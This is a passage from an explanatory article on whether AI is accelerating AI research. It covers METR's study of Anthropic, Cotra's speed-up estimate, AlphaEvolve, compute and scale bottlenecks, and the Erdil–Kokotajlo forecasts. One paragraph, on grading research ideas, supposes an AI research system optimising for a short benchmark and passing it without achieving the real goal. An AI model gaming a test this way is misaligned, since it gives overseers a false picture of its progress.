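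Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model built by Cunningham's team. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range of assumptions that the team considers plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments took up less than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that skill on one chip carries over to frontier research, which nobody has tested. The problems in TasteVal are also already chosen, so it can't show whether a model would have picked the right one.

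### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimates that capability has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

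METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but contributed less to its start in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life". So the models are making Anthropic's researchers faster, but they are still some way from the full automation that the simple model assumes.

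Anthropic withheld evidence from the published version, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are more or less what an outsider would need to estimate r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

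Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from compute as well as methods, and compute is growing no faster than before. If each used to contribute one unit a year, a doubling from two units to four means that methods now contribute three.
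2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows as the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure a little further.

Cotra's rough answer is ten, and some Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Such reports deserve caution. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers now produce eight times as many lines of code, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If Cotra is right, AI already helps a great deal, but the rest of the research process keeps most of that help from speeding up research overall.

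### Advances that AI has already found

The best-documented case of an AI improving its own training is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into tiles, which made a program used to train Gemini 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. (That program must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, since running 23% faster reduces its running time by about 19%.) AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU.

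Automated search has contributed to network design too. In 2017 a Google search program tested many candidates for the simple function applied between a network's matrices and picked one called Swish, which researchers had already proposed under another name. Many language models, including Meta's Llama, use it in a gated form. A later search produced the optimiser Lion, but DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon and AdamW, which people designed.

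These parts are useful, but none is as important as attention. The leading laboratories keep their designs secret, so they may be using more important parts. Anthropic does publish the results of an internal test in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models have quickly become better at this task, but only very inefficient code can be sped up that much. FlashAttention-4 already runs at 71% of its chip's peak speed, so rewriting the same calculation could make it at most about 1.4 times as fast.

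### Where the loop could stall

Experiments need compute, so a thousand AI researchers sharing enough chips for a hundred will spend much of their time waiting. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed chips makes research only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. The formula for the time between doublings then becomes 2^(1/r) / √2, and r has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate.

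A good reply is that better methods let many experiments use less compute, and better judgment makes some of them unnecessary. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled what researchers learned from a given amount of compute, research would again go √(2 × 2) = 2 times as fast, and the threshold would return to 1. This is why TasteVal matters so much to the argument. A laboratory could also buy more chips, but then it would again depend on the supply of chips and money.

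**Some advances show their value only at large scale.** Gundlach's team found this for the transformer, and Yandex's loss spike did not appear in smaller models. An AI that ran thousands of small experiments could discard an advance as important as the transformer because it looked unremarkable. A system that could predict the results of large runs from small ones would avoid this, and models are getting better at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The best have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. But all of those experiments ran on a single chip, so they are weak evidence about predictions across a thousandfold increase in scale. Confirming an advance that depends on scale would still take large runs, and a company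 can do only a few of those a year.

**Research ideas are hard to grade.** Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objects that most of the work of building general intelligence lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replies that pretraining already has such a measure in the loss on unseen text. He adds that general methods bring improvements in many areas at once. Google's researchers built the transformer for translation, and developers created reasoning models using school mathematics and simple code, yet both turned out to be useful almost everywhere. Patel thinks the main gains in data have come from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in law or chemistry.

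Patel's reply works well for making pretraining more efficient, but less well for learning on the job, the ability he thinks is missing. Finding out whether a model improves over six months of employment takes six months, unless someone builds a convincing simulation of the job. Shorter tests exist, such as Patel's measure of how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, but Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3 without becoming able to work as a video editor. An AI system doing research could therefore optimise for such a test and succeed without finding what an employer needs.

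### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Two forecasters disagree about how likely it is that software alone will drive an explosion in AI progress within three years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, puts the chance at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

Erdil questions how long the loop would keep going. An explosion, in which a laboratory gets something like ten years of progress in six months, requires AI systems to keep finding improvements, with fixed chips and roughly fixed real-world data, until efficiency has risen by many factors of ten. Erdil doesn't rule this out but thinks the evidence is too limited for high confidence. In the simple model, r would have to stay above 1 for a long time, and nobody has measured it under such conditions. Erdil's median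 date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 as the alternatives. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He also expects present weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly, because the automated researchers would work on them. On this view, it doesn't matter much that today's models learn inefficiently if they are good enough at research to fix it.

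Kokotajlo's forecast requires full automation within three years and then a strong acceleration. If both were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for the combination to reach 50%. TasteVal and METR's study make full automation in that time more believable than it was a year ago. They provide much less evidence for the acceleration, because METR measured a laboratory where people still did the most important work and training compute was still growing. Erdil's lower figure therefore seems easier to defend on the published evidence, though METR's withheld evidence on bottlenecks could change that.

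The two disagree less than it appears from their numbers, and both told Patel that even Erdil's probability is high enough to call for a serious plan. Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that are relevant to the missing abilities. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
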